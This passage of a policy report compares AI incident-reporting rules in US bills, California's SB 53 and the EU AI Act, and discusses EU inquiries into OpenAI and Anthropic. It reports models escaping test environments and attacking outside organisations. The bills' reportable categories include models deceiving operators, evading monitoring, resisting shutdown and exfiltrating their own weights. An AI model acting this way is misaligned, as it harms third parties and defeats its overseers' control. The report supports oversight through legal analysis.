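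NIST could run the database itself or hand it to a university, a research institution or a group of them. The bill uses small-business law's definition of a research institution, which covers non-profit bodies and federally funded research centres, so MITRE might be eligible.

The text does not protect people who report flaws. NIST is not a regulator, which may reassure some companies, and the 2015 Act could cover the details of an attack. The Act would be less help to a developer whose chatbot harms its users without an attacker being involved.

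### H.R. 9477: reports within seven days

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make reporting mandatory for some developers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill, which would give the Department of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have seven days to report any "reportable activity" they knew of or reasonably believed had occurred.

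The list of reportable activity has three main parts. The first is behaviour by the model, such as deceiving its operators, getting around safeguards or resisting shutdown. The second is theft, or a credible attempt at theft, of a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it learned in training. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities at great scale, speeding up AI research, or helping people make biological weapons they could not make otherwise. The Commerce Department could add items to the list.

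Requiring developers to report capabilities is unusual for an incident law. A developer might have to notify the government because of what its own tests revealed, before anyone had used the model. The rules on behaviour are also broad. They exempt tests designed to provoke misconduct, but only if the model is not in live use and its behaviour does not suggest that it would act similarly once it is. They set no minimum severity, so a coding agent that bypasses a minor restriction might qualify. Unless Commerce narrowed the rules by regulation, it could receive far more reports than it could usefully read.

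The bill covers near misses only if the event was likely, posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or by someone outside the company. A developer would have to report that a user obtained instructions for a weapon but lacked the skill to follow them, but not that its own filter stopped the instructions at the last moment. The AI Incident Database draws a similar line for its "near harms". The rule spares developers from reporting every successful safeguard, but it also means Commerce would not hear about safeguards that barely worked.

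In return for compulsory reporting, H.R. 9477 offers stronger protection than the 2015 Act:

- Neither a court nor a regulator could use the report against the developer in a case over the incident. The same goes for material that the developer created solely to prepare the report.
- Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules themselves.
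- The public could not obtain it under freedom-of-information laws.

Injured people could still sue using other evidence. This might include records of an internal investigation, since engineers usually write those to fix a problem and not solely to inform Commerce. The bill therefore only partly solves the liability problem McGregor describes.

A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day the violation continued. Commerce could share reports with other agencies, including the intelligence services. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. It could also use the information to prevent a danger. That would presumably let it warn other developers, but the bill does not require it to warn them or publish anything.

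### The FRONTIER Act

The third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, makes incident reporting one part of a wider system of audits and published safety plans. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is its sponsor. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

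- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

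The developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Members of the public could also submit reports in confidence, which might help employees who think their company is hiding something. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to review. From 2028, Congress and the president would receive an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

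The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need to know, but unlike H.R. 9477, it does not stop anyone from using a report in court. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. Moran's scheme leans towards learning and Obernolte's towards accountability, the two policy goals set out by Wei and Heim.

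### What each would catch

Judging by their definitions, the playbook and the three bills would probably treat the same events as follows:

| Event | CISA's playbook | H.R. 9333 | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider tricks a bank's chatbot into leaking customer data | Incident | The weakness is a flaw | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights | Incident | The gap they used may be a flaw | Report within 7 days | Report within 72 hours |
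| A frontier model in live use deceives its operators to avoid monitoring | Unclear, as nobody attacked it | Flaw | Report within 7 days | Report within 72 hours if catastrophic risk is materially greater |
| Tests show that a model could help novices make a biological weapon | Outside its scope | Probably a flaw | Report within 7 days if the risk is serious | Not an incident |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Outside its scope | Flaw | Excluded unless Commerce adds it | Excluded |

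The two compulsory schemes focus on rare and extreme dangers. Neither would require a report of a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, though the AI Incident Database would record one. H.R. 9333 could capture the chatbot's behaviour as a flaw, but only if someone reported it voluntarily, and recording the death itself would have to wait until NIST had studied incident tracking.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, a condition that the FRONTIER Act drops.

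None of the three federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, as H.R. 9720 did, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

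## Mandatory reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates two separate duties to report incidents. One applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or ranks emergency patients. The other applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses it. As of December 2026, only the duty on model providers has much practical effect, because an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

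### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
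- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" broadens the Act's definition of a serious incident. If a doctor relies on software that misreads a scan, the patient's resulting injury may count even though the doctor made the final decision. But the harm must have happened, so near misses and hazards don't count. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also requires harm, but the harm doesn't have to be serious.

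Companies complain that they cannot tell where the threshold lies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that it is difficult to get everyone to assess the threshold in the same way. For example, one country's regulator might call a two-day hospital shutdown irreversible because patients missed treatment, while another might not because the hospital reopened.

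The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* takes the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants the duty to apply widely. Even read broadly, the duty would not cover near misses.

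### How Article 73 works

The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the current text of the Act, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

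There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

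The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes without first telling the authorities. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. They must also immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they act on it.

Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead. Under the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a high-risk hiring tool built on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office, which would pass the information to a national authority.

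The reporting duty is narrower where other EU laws already require reports. For medical devices, and for many high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent duties under other laws, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins gives critical infrastructure under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive as an example. Providers would report a death or a power failure under the other law, so no single authority would necessarily receive all the reports about AI.

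Penalties are uneven too. The Act's standard fine is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but Article 73 is not among the provisions it covers. The penalty for failing to report to a national authority therefore depends largely on national law. Under the July amendment, the AI Office can impose the standard fine for any breach involving the systems it supervises. It can also charge a company that defies its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

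### Which duties apply in December 2026

The amendment postponed the three sections of the Act's Chapter III that classify AI systems as high-risk and set most of the requirements for them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the ninth chapter, which contains it. But the article binds only providers of "high-risk AI systems", and the amendment did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk. The better reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until those rules apply. The amendment supports this reading by calling for equivalent reporting rules for machinery by August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk regime.

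Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Providers may keep selling new units of the same model. In 2029, a private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged product whose maker has no duty under the Act to report its failures. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

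The Commission's guidance is also late. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't issue a draft for comment until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). When it proposed the amendment that November, it still listed the guidance as in preparation, and it appears not to have published a final version since. The draft template sets out the minimum information a provider should record and send, but it may still change.

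### A hospital case

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling software that ranks patients in emergency departments. On 1 March a faulty update puts some patients too low in the queue at a hospital in Lyon. The update also destroys records that the hospital has not backed up, and the hospital turns ambulances away. Assume that the software is not a medical device and that no other EU law requires the company to report the failure.

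| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The hospital discovers the failure and contacts the company | The two-day limit starts, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| 2 March | The company has not answered for 24 hours | The hospital takes over the duty to report |
| 3 March | The hospital sends the French authority an incomplete report | This is the last day for a first report |
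| 4 March | A patient whom the software ranked too low dies | The death needs reporting as soon as anyone responsible suspects a link |
| 10 March | The authority has had the first report for seven days | It must have taken appropriate measures by now |
| 14 March | Ten days have passed since the hospital learned of the death | This is the last day to report it |

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the 24-hour rule comes from the Commission's consultation. The rule matters because the deployer often learns of a failure first.

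Small changes to the facts would change the reporting duty. If the patient had survived with a serious injury, the deadline for reporting her case would have been 15 days. If the hospital had restored its records within an hour and nobody had been hurt, there would probably have been nothing to report. If the software were a medical device, the death would fall under the rules for devices, and Article 73 would apply only if, for example, the software had ranked patients lower because of their ethnicity.

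### General-purpose models

The second duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report the relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

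The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

| Outcome | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
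| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the time limit runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day limit covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, so the code extends reporting to events that may not yet have hurt anyone. The five-day limit is shorter than the limits in H.R. 9477 and California's SB 53.

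The Commission has issued a separate template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects companies less than H.R. 9477 does, because the AI Act does not bar courts or regulators from using the report against them.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk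 models. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might reveal incidents that their employers have not reported.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

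The AI Office judged the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the questions included how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. This suggests that the Commission did not already have a full set of incident reports. It is not publicly known whether either company filed an incident report.

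The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, as of early December, it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The Act's research exemption may give the companies a defence. Article 2(8), quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because a model can be dangerous well before its release. If the exemption applies, a company would have no duty under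 Article 55 to report that an unreleased model had escaped and attacked someone.

One reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development". People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument works only if Article 55 already applied to the models concerned, which is disputed. Another reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

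A more promising reply is that a company can place a model on the market without selling it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies use only in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the exception for purely internal uses does not cover systemic-risk models.

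OpenAI's case may therefore depend on how it was using its model before the escape. According to the company's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. The Commission could argue that the Act applied if OpenAI's staff were already using that model for everyday work, but the case for the exemption looks much stronger if they were only testing it. Anthropic would have a weaker defence if the version of Claude involved was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption ends once a model reaches the market.

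### Who learns from the reports

MITRE's portal would accept reports of any of these events, whatever the outcome of the legal argument. The Act requires reports only from certain providers, and usually only after serious harm, but the EU can fine a frontier developer that fails to report. MITRE relies on voluntary reports.

The two systems also send reports to different readers. Members of MITRE's trusted group can use the reports to protect their own systems. Under the Act, reports go to regulators, who know which company is involved and can order it to fix the problem. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anyone to publish the reports or warn other developers, and the Commission appears not to have published any. A rival lab with the same weakness in its test environment might learn of it only if the company or the press made the incident public.

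Regulators depend on what companies tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results and how much computing power a company has used.
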